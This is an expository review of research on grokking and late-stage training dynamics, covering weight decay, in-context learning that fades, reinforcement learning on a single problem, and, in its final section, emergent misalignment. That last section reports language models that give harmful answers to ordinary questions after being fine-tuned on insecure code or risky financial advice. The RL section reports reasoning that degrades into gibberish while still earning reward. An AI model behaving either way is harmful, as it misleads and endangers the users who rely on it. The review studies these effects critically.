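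Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay matters in grokking mainly because it stops the scores from growing and so prevents rounding errors. This would explain why weight decay is so often needed. It would not explain why, after the training set shrank, Varma and colleagues' networks abandoned a rule they had already learned, which circuit efficiency explains better.

The remedies mostly didn't help outside the small tasks. StableMax lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 69.3% to 65.9%. In a language model trained on WikiText-103, it reduced how often the correct word was among the model's five best guesses from 60.5% to 51.9%. ⊥Grad was slightly worse than standard training on both tasks, though it gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. Rounding errors in the softmax evidently weren't limiting these larger networks.

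### Slingshots

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam can also move a network away from the solution it has reached. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Thilak and colleagues, who observed sudden spikes in the training loss during grokking experiments and called them slingshots. Some networks generalised after these spikes without weight decay.

Softmax collapse could be the cause. If rounding sets many gradients to zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks, so when a gradient returns, Adam divides it by a very small number. With Adam's usual settings, a steady gradient that returns after a long gap produces steps of up to six or seven times the learning rate. This can happen to many parameters at once.

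Two findings support the idea. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots disappear in 64-bit arithmetic. Thilak and colleagues found that raising the small constant in Adam's denominator, which limits such steps, stopped both slingshots and grokking. But Prieto and colleagues consider the link an open question and note that networks can grok without slingshots.

A slingshot raises the training loss before the network settles again, so it doesn't directly purge errors. It acts more like a random kick than steady pressure, and where the network settles depends on whatever else favours one solution over another.

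### When generalisation collapses

Late changes to a network can also ruin a good solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network for ten million steps on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 of each digit. They used squared error, 64-bit arithmetic throughout, and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005 and zero weight decay. They made the initial weights eight times their usual size.

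The network fitted its training images within about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on new images then rose quickly and peaked at around one million steps. By ten million steps, it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. Prakash and Martin call this a return to chance, which overstates the drop, since guessing among ten digits would give 10%. In another run, with initial weights four times the usual size, accuracy on new images averaged 89% while the network generalized well and 62% afterwards, and the weight norm rose from about 17 to 28.

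A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 also deteriorated, with its average accuracy on unseen pairs falling from 97% to 68%. Its strongest frequencies stayed the same, but the top one's share of the signal in the input representation fell from 22% to 2%. Prakash and Martin don't say whether this run used weight decay, so the digit experiment is the better test of change without it.

As accuracy fell, a few weights in the digit network became extremely large. One in the first layer reached about −14.8, while most others stayed near zero. The strongest pattern in that layer came to look like a handwritten 8. The researchers conclude that the network had begun to memorise particular training images, though the timing alone doesn't prove that these weights caused the collapse in accuracy.

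Weight decay did not cause this result, because it was switched off. When the researchers set it to 0.01, the network lost only a little accuracy after its peak and then held steady. Ungrokking can't explain the result either, because the training set never shrank. One plausible cause is AdamW, whose steps need not shrink along with the gradient. Noise from the random batches of 200 images could therefore move the weights far even when the loss is almost zero.

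Training accuracy was perfect during the collapse, but the training loss may still have been falling. If it was, the network reduced tiny errors on 1,000 training images and, in doing so, began to make mistakes on thousands of new ones. If it wasn't, the optimizer was moving the weights without correcting anything. Nine million more steps made this network much worse, contrary to the assumption behind the objection to weak selection that a network which keeps changing will eventually lose its small errors.

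## Late training that improves common cases and worsens rare ones

Once a network has memorised a small training set, late training has almost no errors left to remove. The regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained is a better case for studying purging. It received 256 new sequences at each of its 500,000 steps, so any mistake it made regularly kept adding to its training loss. Late in the run, it was still improving on ordinary sequences but got worse on a kind that almost never came up.

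### Learning a rule from examples

Every sequence has its own hidden rule, a list of four random numbers t. The network sees examples of the rule, each with an input x, also a list of four random numbers, and an output

y = t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + t₃x₃ + t₄x₄ + noise

The network has to predict the output for each input from the examples before it, with up to eight inputs per sequence. This is called in-context learning because the network works out the rule from these examples without changing its weights.

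In the first 1,000 steps the network learned to predict roughly zero every time, which is the best it can do without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. The next two stages were LR3, from step 40,000 to step 126,000, and LR4, from step 126,000 to step 320,000. The same stages appeared in all five training runs.

### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues marked off these stages with the local learning coefficient, their measure of complexity. It depends on how many nearby settings of the parameters are almost as good as the current one. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

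V(ε) ≈ C · ε^k

where C is a constant and k is the local learning coefficient. With a single parameter w, k depends on how the loss rises as w moves away from zero:

| Extra loss | Width of the range with extra loss below ε | k |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| None | Does not shrink | 0 |

When each parameter adds its own separate term to the loss, the parameters' values of k add up. The coefficient therefore resembles a count of the parameters in use, in which those that barely matter count for less. It doesn't measure curvature, since an extra loss of 100w² gives the same k = 1/2 as w². The range is ten times narrower but shrinks at the same rate.

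In a real network, nobody can calculate V(ε) directly. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator by Lau and colleagues, which starts at the current weights and takes a random walk. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

k ≈ B × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where B sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. If many directions are flat, the walk can wander far without raising the loss, so the estimate is low. For the regression network, the researchers ran ten walks of 5,000 steps at each saved point in training and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each.

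In the estimate, the pull towards the starting point makes very shallow directions count for less than they should. The definition also applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. The researchers still got stable estimates, but they say that explaining why is an open problem.

### Fewer working parts and worse answers on large inputs

The estimated complexity fell markedly during LR3 and LR4. One likely reason involves layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal numbers and multiplies each by a learned weight. Many of the weights in the normalisation step just before the output fell to zero, so the prediction came to depend on only a handful of the network's 64 internal dimensions. In LR4, many weights in earlier layers also fell to zero. When such a weight reaches zero, other parameters that act on the same dimension can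 stop affecting the output, which lowers k. Hoogland and colleagues present this as a conjecture and say that it may not explain the whole drop.

The researchers used weight decay for their language model but trained the regression network without weight decay or dropout, so weight decay can't explain the collapse. They call the collapse a clear example of implicit regularization. Noise from the random batches is one possible source of this regularization, especially because the learning rate rose for the first 250,000 steps, through all of LR3 and much of LR4. The researchers acknowledge that there is no full theory of simplifying stages like these, since the leading accounts describe networks moving towards more complex solutions.

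The training loss also contributed. Predictions based on the first few examples kept improving for the whole run. Because every sequence was new, this improvement lowered the expected training loss, so it was purging. The collapse happened at the same time but looks more like simplification.

Hoogland and colleagues tested the network on unusual inputs by multiplying the variance of x by a factor g. Between about steps 4,000 and 23,000, the network got better at moderately oversized inputs. Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, it got worse when g was above about 3.2, which corresponds to inputs about 1.8 times their normal size. The network kept improving when the researchers scaled up the hidden rule t instead.

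Sequences with such large inputs are rare in training. A full sequence contains 32 input numbers, and the average of their squares is typically near 1. The chance that this average reaches 3.2 or more is about four in a billion, so a run of 128 million sequences would contain about 0.5 such sequences on average. An improvement of 0.00001 in squared error on ordinary sequences would outweigh an increase of about 2,000 on sequences this extreme.

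The collapse of the normalisation weights may have reduced accuracy on large inputs without improving predictions on ordinary ones, so the timing doesn't prove that there was a trade-off between the two. Either way, the training loss put almost no pressure on the network to stay accurate on large inputs.

### Copying a label or remembering it

In-context learning can disappear late in training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer to label drawings of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled drawing. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching drawing, which is in-context learning, or remember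 the character's label, which the researchers call in-weights learning.

A test on sequences with two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, showed which strategy the network was using. Remembered labels don't help on this test, so a network that doesn't use the examples scores 50%. Accuracy rose and then declined over a run of up to 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same setup stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it missed the decline. The training loss kept falling as test accuracy declined, even though the network already labelled every training sequence correctly.

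The same decline happened at every network depth the researchers tried. It also happened when they replaced the drawings with representations of word fragments from the LLaMA language models, whenever in-context learning emerged. The decline was slower when there were more characters to learn.

Both strategies give the right label, but Singh and colleagues suggest that copying is slightly less reliable, because attention never settles entirely on the matching drawings. Suppose copying gives the right label a probability of 0.999 and remembering gives it 0.9999. The losses are then about 0.001 and 0.0001, so switching to remembering lowers the loss slightly, which could explain why it replaces copying.

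The effect of regularization supports this explanation. An L2 penalty on the weights slowed the decline, and at suitable strengths in-context learning persisted for as long as training ran, while the remembered labels faded instead. Copying evidently needs a smaller parameter norm, so the penalty favoured it even though the training loss favoured remembering. The penalty therefore opposed the late change, whereas in the usual case of grokking weight decay drives it.

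Too much regularisation brought the decline back and also kept the network from memorising the labels. Weight decay helped preserve in-context learning when applied to the image encoder or the transformer's non-attention layers, but not when applied to the attention layers alone. Earlier research had found that the non-attention layers store memorised facts, so penalising them may have protected copying by discouraging memorisation.

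### Two strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the mechanism in a network with only two attention layers. Each sequence had two labelled drawings of characters and a third to label, from a set of 12,800 characters. A hybrid strategy replaced copying. The network remembered the third drawing's label but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence.

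The researchers showed this by swapping the two labels. If training had paired X with 24 and Y with 25, the test sequence paired X with 25 and Y with 24. A network that copies from the sequence would label a new X as 25, while one that uses the hybrid strategy would label it 24. The network copied at first, but by the end it almost always gave the label it remembered from training. When the correct label was missing from the sequence, the network was right only 0.08% of the time.

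The two strategies use the same second layer, which picks out a label in the sequence and copies it to the output. In the copying strategy, the first layer attaches information about each drawing to the label that follows it, while in the hybrid strategy it processes the label on its own. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network barely changed their behaviour, except in versions from the very start of training. The late change in behaviour therefore came from the first layer.

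Sharing a layer helps explain why copying appears at all. The network struggled to learn from data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from a finished hybrid network. The hybrid strategy therefore helps copying emerge and later displaces it, a combination the researchers call "coopetition".

They also built a small mathematical model of the competition. Leaving out some detail, its loss is

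(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + a penalty for using both strategies

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of copying and of the hybrid strategy. Copying is quicker to learn, so E₁ reaches almost zero first. What remains is about μE₂. If μ is zero, nothing favours the hybrid strategy any more and copying persists. If μ is 0.1, the gradient keeps reducing E₂, and the penalty for using both strategies then eliminates copying.

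If copying loses because matching two different drawings of a character is imperfect, then using an identical drawing should remove its disadvantage. The researchers tested this, and in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, but the comparison run for that network had not fully lost the ability either.

This is the strongest evidence for purging among these experiments, because the late change lowered the training loss, went against a regularizer, and stopped when the researchers removed the likely source of the extra loss. One weakness is that identical drawings make copying easier to learn as well as more accurate. The final strategy also may not always be permanent, since in-context learning faded and then came back in one version with extra layers and fewer drawings per character.

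### The trade-off between loss and complexity

A similar change happens in regression when the hidden rules come from a limited set. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, again without weight decay. They drew each network's rules from a fixed list of between 1 and 32,768 rules.

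A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which allows for any rule and shades its estimate slightly towards zero because of the noise. Or it can memorise the list and average its rules, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples well. Suppose that a rule is a single slope, that training uses only slopes 1 and 3, and that the network sees noiseless examples at x = 1 and x = 2. With the same noise setting as Carroll and colleagues, the predictions for x = 3 are:

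| True slope | Correct answer | Ridge regression | Memorised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, from the list | 9 | 8.78 | 9.00 |
| 2.2, new | 6.6 | 6.44 | 9.00 |

The memorised list reduces the squared error by 0.05 on the familiar slope and increases it by 5.7 on the new one. The new slope never occurs in training, so using the list lowers the training loss.

With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and later switched to the memorised list. Their error on new rules fell and then rose again, with its lowest point at step 2,570 for 16 rules and step 14,700 for 128. With very few rules, the networks went almost directly to the memorised list, and with 362 or more they settled on ridge regression.

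Carroll and colleagues explain the delay with a result from Bayesian statistics. After n samples, a Bayesian learner favours the more complex of two solutions once

n × (difference in loss) > (difference in k) × log n

Complexity matters more at first, but n grows faster than log n, so in this theory the solution with the lower loss is eventually favored, however small its advantage. A smaller advantage delays the switch. If the difference in k is 50, the switch comes after about 55,000 samples when the difference in loss is 0.01, and after about 670,000 when it is 0.001.

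The measurements partly fit. The estimated complexity of the networks that memorised rose with the number of rules, and it passed that of the ridge networks at about the point where the temporary ridge phase appeared. Beyond 32 rules, it unexpectedly stopped rising. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the researchers claim only a qualitative resemblance. Their formula doesn't cover grokking, where complexity falls.

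The experiment supports weak selection in another respect. Memorising the list would lower the expected training loss for any finite number of rules, but networks given 362 or more never memorised it, and their training had already converged. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change. Storing 362 rules takes only 2,896 numbers, so storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, though computing with that many rules may be harder. Smaller networks stopped memorising at slightly shorter lists, which suggests capacity has some effect.

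Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in regression, classification and a task that involved drawing coloured balls from urns. They modelled each network's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising strategy, with weights that depend on loss and complexity. With three adjustable numbers, the model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It also predicted that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, which matched the experimental results.

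Turnbull and Simon (2026) give a newer account that doesn't involve competing circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, they studied kernel regression, which keeps its features fixed and learns only how to combine them. As the number of training samples grows, the method learns the simplest parts of the memorising solution first. With terms up to the third degree, the result is close to ridge regression. The higher-degree terms then pull its predictions towards the rules on the training list. So generalisation here is an early stage of memorisation, and the late change removes the smaller remaining errors.

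Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers. When they removed the finer statistical irregularities from the list of rules without changing its length, memorisation came much later. Their theory covers regression, so it doesn't overturn the evidence of shared layers in the character task. In both cases, though, the network keeps reducing its error on the training sequences while its behaviour on unfamiliar ones gets worse.

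### How much rare cases count

These experiments are the best candidates for examples of purging because a small advantage on common inputs seems to determine which strategy the network uses. When the copied label is slightly less certain than the remembered one, the difference affects every training sequence, and its effects add up over millions of steps until the network changes strategy. This contradicts any version of the weak-selection argument in which training cannot remove errors too small to see on a loss curve.

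Training does much less to correct an error that matters only occasionally, because the training loss averages over all sequences. Changes to the same weights that help common sequences can also undo any correction.

How often each character appears also matters in the character task. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in earlier experiments where some characters were common and most were rare, a network could memorise the common ones and still copy the labels of the rare ones. In their own runs, a moderate imbalance of this kind greatly delayed both the rise and the decline of in-context learning, which never emerged when a few characters dominated the data.

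Some failures in these experiments are better evidence for weak selection than others. Swapped labels and new rules never occur in the training data, so handling them badly is not a training error, and stronger selection would only make the network specialise faster. Sequences of very large inputs can occur in the regression transformer's data, so handling them badly is a training error, but one that adds almost nothing to the expected loss. A more informative experiment would add such sequences at a rate of one in 1,000, then one in 100,000, and train for equally long each time. If selection is weak, the ability to handle them should survive at the higher rate and could still disappear at the lower one.

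## Late change in language models

Most of the experiments so far trained a small network on one narrow task. A large language model learns from text on almost every subject and usually sees each passage only once, and its training loss never gets close to zero. Weight decay, which drove much of the late change in small networks, also has less time to act. Researchers have still found late changes in language models, but most of the evidence can't distinguish purging from simplification.

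### Text that doesn't repeat

Pretraining typically makes a single pass through the data, as *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) notes. The model therefore predicts each passage before training on it, so the training loss is also a test loss. Before grokking, a small network can reach a low training loss by memorising answers, even if its general rule is bad. This mostly doesn't work in pretraining, because the next batch contains different text. For the same reason, the delay between memorising and generalising disappeared when Nanda and colleagues gave their transformer fresh sums at every step.

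A language model's loss stays well above zero because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. If ten words are equally likely to come next, even a perfect model has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A flattening loss curve could mean that the model is close to the lowest possible loss, or that it is still learning patterns that each have little effect on the average. If it learns a pattern that cuts the loss by 2 on one word in 100,000, the average loss falls by 0.00002, which is too little to see on an ordinary graph.

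Late improvement is more likely to be purging in pretraining than in modular addition, because almost any mistake about ordinary text eventually adds to the training loss.

### How long weight decay takes

By itself, weight decay shrinks a weight to 37% of its size in about 1/(ηλ) steps. With AdamW this number has a second meaning, which *Power Lines* (2025) credits to Wang and Aitchison. The weights at any moment are a moving average of past updates, in which an update made s steps ago counts for

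e^(−ηλs)

of its original size. After 1/(ηλ) steps, an update has lost most of its direct effect on the weights, unless later updates repeat it.

A recipe documented in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows how this works out. The researchers trained six-layer language models with a learning rate of 0.0003, held constant for most of the run, and a weight decay of 0.1, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes as typical for language models. That gives

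1/(0.0003 × 0.1) ≈ 33,000 steps.

The run lasted 170,000 steps, or about five times as long. Other recipes give weight decay much less time to act. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports a learning rate that peaked at 0.000025 and fell to 0.000009, again with a weight decay of 0.1. Even at the peak learning rate, 1/(ηλ) is 400,000 steps, which is longer than the entire 270,000-step run.

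| Run | 1/(ηλ) | Length of run | Left of a weight after decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues' transformer | 1,000 steps | 40,000 steps | Almost nothing |
| *Lost in Backpropagation* | 33,000 steps | 170,000 steps | 0.6% |
| *Bielik 11B v3* | At least 400,000 steps | 270,000 steps | About 63% |

The last column adds up the decay over the whole run because the learning rate changes. *Straight to Zero* similarly notes that ηλ at a single moment doesn't determine how much each past update contributes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that AdamW applies decay once per step, so doubling the batch size while training on the same text halves the total decay unless λ or η is raised.

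In Nanda and colleagues' network, cleanup ended after about 14/(ηλ) steps. For the six-layer models, that would be about 470,000 steps, nearly three times the length of the actual run. The comparison is rough because the time to grok also depends on the task and the amount of data. But it suggests that a pretraining run may stop long before weight decay has finished selecting between two solutions that predict the text equally well.

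Weight decay can still matter late in training. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) measured what changes the typical size of the weights in a model with 70 million parameters. The learning signal accounted for 88–94% of the force on weight size during the weights' early growth, but weight decay dominated near the end. However, AdamW multiplies both by the learning rate, so all changes to the weights were slowing down by the time weight decay dominated.

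Weight decay can also shrink weights that are useful only occasionally. The six-layer models trained on 128 sequences per step, so a situation that arises in one sequence in a million came up about once every 7,800 steps, or 22 times in the whole run. Between two appearances, weight decay alone would shrink the weights used only in that situation by about 21%, whether they held a correct rule or an error.

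### Benchmarks that improve after the loss levels off

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten saved versions of the model, evenly spaced through pretraining. For each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry), they compared the loss on 10,000 training passages with accuracy on 10,000 test questions.

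The researchers counted a passage as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. "Steadily predicted" would be a better description than "memorised". They chose each area's threshold so that 20–25% of passages would qualify before the last saved version, and for chemistry they tried thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token, a word or piece of a word, a probability of about 0.14. The researchers acknowledge that a passage can also qualify before the model has trained on it.

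To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each saved version to follow instructions and then tested it on the questions. They grouped the passages by when their loss settled and the questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, then matched each group of passages with the group of questions most similar in content. In all four matched pairs they show for mathematics, accuracy rose after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages whose loss settled later. In mathematics and code, the model also had to memorise many more passages than in the other two areas before accuracy rose sharply.

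Part of this pattern results from the grouping. Passages selected because their loss has settled will show a flat loss afterwards, and questions selected because the model starts answering them correctly at a certain point will show a jump in accuracy there. The finding is that accuracy jumped after the loss settled, and how much later depends on where the researchers set both thresholds.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, passages from the same subject area came to use more similar sequences of experts. The change was largest in the early layers, while in the final layer the sequences became less similar. Sequences for mathematics and code did not steadily become more similar to each other, which suggests that the change did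 not affect all inputs alike.

Sharing experts at a constant loss looks like simplification. Test accuracy was also higher when the sequences were more similar, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 between accuracy and the distance separating the sequences, while training loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy. But these correlations come from fewer than ten saved versions, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also prove a bound that links simpler routing to better generalisation, but their proof assumes a one-layer model with a fixed router, whereas the routing in OLMoE changed.

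The study can't show why accuracy rose, because it follows a single training run, with no comparison run that used a different weight decay or different data. While the loss on one group of passages was flat, the model was still learning from the rest of its training text. Training on more algebra could improve its test answers without changing its loss on passages it already predicted well, in which case the late gain would come from ordinary learning on other examples.

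### A lag in learning grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study without fine-tuning, reported in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They argue that fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the pattern in OLMoE comes from pretraining alone. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and saved them every 100 steps.

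They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. From each pair the researchers took the shortest phrase that shows the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. They then compared when accuracy first reached 80% on the exposed and the unexposed pairs. With 60 million parameters, three runs gave these lags:

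| Grammatical contrast | Lag in steps |
|---|---|
| this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 |
| Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 |
| the students perform / the student perform | 300, 900, not reached |
| the mushroom went bad / gone bad | 500, 600, 500 |
| there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 |

The researchers chose these from 67 sets of sentence pairs. They left out sets that the models learned almost immediately or never learned, and those that didn't suit the method. Six remained, and they dropped one because it showed no lag in any run. To check the others, they randomly divided the same pairs 1,000 times, keeping each group's original size. Random divisions rarely produced lags as long as the real ones, so chance and group size are unlikely to explain the lags.

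Word frequency is harder to rule out. The words in a phrase that appears in the training text are probably more common than those in a phrase that doesn't, and a model may learn grammar for common words first. Random divisions can't test this because they mix common and rare words. The model also had relevant training for the unexposed pairs, since other sentences in its training text followed the same grammatical rule.

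This late change also didn't happen on a plateau. The training loss that Muckatira and colleagues list fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. The models were at the start of training, when nearly everything improves. Weight decay is an unlikely cause that early. At their learning rate (η) of 0.001 and a typical decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1, the timescale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ), would be 10,000 steps, five times the length of the run.

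The models reorganised as they learned. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that relate one word to another. In a few of them, attention from the word that varied to the word that determined its form increased sharply. For "this sketch", one head's attention from "sketch" to "this" rose by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a plausible mechanism for the grammatical rule, but the researchers didn't disable the head to see whether the model needed it.

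Neither pretraining study can distinguish purging from simplification. One test would be to restart training twice from a saved checkpoint, once without weight decay and once without the relevant kind of text, and see which change stops the improvement.

### One problem, two thousand steps

Researchers have run experiments of this kind in reinforcement learning. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes rewarded solutions more likely. Reward replaces the training loss here, and higher reward corresponds to lower loss.

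Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single problem. Most of their experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a problem about wind pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already do nearly all of this problem. In 57.8% of 128 attempts, it gave 12.7 or 12.70, an answer more accurate than the 12.8 that the checker accepted.

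At each training step, the model wrote 1,024 solutions to this one problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, nearly as high as the 73.6% it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.0%.

Accuracy on the training problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average on the six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. That gain may be slightly overstated, because step 1,540 was the saved version with the best average on those same benchmarks. Training on a geometry problem instead raised the average by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

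To find out what caused the gains, the researchers trained on the sail problem with different parts of the method switched on. The method normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, weight decay, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next words.

| What training included | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.8% | 15.4% |
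| Reward and weight decay | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Reward, weight decay and drift penalty | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| All four | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Weight decay and drift penalty, no reward | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% | 8.8% |

Weight decay changed the result by two problems out of 500. Wang and colleagues conclude that their effect differs from grokking, which depends heavily on regularizers. But weight decay was too weak to have much effect in this run. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and λ = 0.01, its timescale, 1/(ηλ), is 100 million updates, and the run made about 16,000. Decay alone would have shrunk a weight by less than 0.02%. Power and colleagues' longest run also showed that grokking can happen without weight decay, so this result alone can't distinguish the two effects. It does rule out weight decay as the cause in these runs.

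The reward accounts for most of the total gain, but the gain after saturation depends on the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the six-benchmark average improved little after about step 150, about when accuracy on the training problem levelled off. Adding the bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied solutions during training added another 0.8. The researchers report this comparison only for the sail problem, so the bonus may not explain the larger late gain with the geometry problem.

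Much of the total gain came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. The untrained model often failed to put its final answer in the format the checker required. When the researchers rewarded correct formatting alone, regardless of whether the answer was right, the model reached 65.4% on MATH500, a gain about four-fifths as large as that from the usual reward. The entropy bonus alone also helped for about the first 20 steps, perhaps for the same reason, before it made the model's output random.

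### When every answer earns the same reward

The entropy bonus matters after saturation because of how this kind of training scores solutions. The algorithm, called GRPO, compares solutions to the same problem within a group. Each solution gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are the advantages for a group of eight, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

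| Right answers in the group | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight solutions are right, every reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero for each. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The group contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient, even if some of its solutions are clumsy.

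A single wrong answer restores the signal, and the algorithm pushes harder against it than against each of four wrong answers. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the 1,024 solutions in a step contain one mistake on average, and about two steps in three provide a signal. If the model made one mistake in a million solutions, a mistake would appear only about once every 1,000 steps. Selection by reward therefore weakens because mistakes become too rare to sample, even though the algorithm still pushes strongly against each one.

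According to Wang and colleagues, the entropy bonus keeps the model trying different solutions, some of which fail, and the reward then discourages the failures. They confirmed that the reward part of the gradient stayed above zero after step 100. On this account, late training removes mistakes that the entropy bonus keeps creating, so it isn't purging a small error left over from early training. It is closer to simplification, because a regularizer moves the model among solutions that earn about the same reward. However, the model's solutions to the training problem grew longer, not simpler.

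Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the vanishing signal directly in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They kept only training problems that a model had solved in all eight of its attempts, then trained it on those problems for two passes. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 35.8 to 38.7 for one with 4 billion. Some signal probably remained, because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time still has about a two in three chance of solving it in all eight attempts.

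The researchers then asked the model to write wrong solutions on purpose and put two of them in each group of eight. The average rose to 31.5 for the smaller model and 41.2 for the larger one. They also tried adding imaginary zero rewards when computing the group's average. This gives every right answer a positive advantage but provides no example of a mistake. With three zeros, the smaller model reached 30.7, but the larger one reached only 35.9, about where it had started. A nonzero gradient was evidently not enough for the larger model, which needed wrong solutions to learn from.

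### Late change that the reward ignores

In the one-problem experiment, the model's solutions to the training problem began to deteriorate after about 1,400 steps with the sail problem and 1,800 with the geometry problem. By step 1,860, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct calculations with long stretches of meaningless text in several languages, though they still gave the accepted answer. On test problems, its reasoning stayed readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500.

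The reward depended only on the final answer, so a garbled solution earned as much as a readable one with the same answer. The drift penalty did discourage gibberish, but its weight was only 0.001. The entropy bonus favours varied text and may have caused the change, though the researchers don't report whether it also happens without the bonus. Because the training objective barely penalised the gibberish, more selection of the same kind would not have removed it.

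The reward can also reinforce an error. When the researchers changed the accepted answer to 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, its best score on MATH500 was 57.0%. When they used a large wrong number that the model never guessed, its best score was 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone.

### Misalignment as the remaining loss shrinks

Small reductions in training loss can also accompany large changes in a model's behavior on unrelated inputs. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a language model on narrow but harmful material, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can lead it to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They call this emergent misalignment.

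Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared this effect with the loss on the narrow data. They fine-tuned several models, mostly with 32 billion parameters, and used other language models to score the answers for harmlessness. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss. If this relationship is exact, halving the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 adds as much misalignment as halving it from 2 to 1, although the first drop is a tenth as large.

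They also looked for a way for the model to learn the financial advice without the broader harm. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, but found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. Such a solution may still exist, since they searched only by changing the learning rate.

Here the pressure to fit the data produced the bad behaviour. Risky financial advice was optimal under the training objective, and the loss did not measure the model's answers to the unrelated questions. As in the experiments where in-context learning faded, the model kept improving on its training data while its behaviour elsewhere got worse.

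The effect is also fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They measured misalignment with 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Misalignment jumped in the first phase, fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and did not return in the third phase, so the safe training seemed to have removed it permanently.

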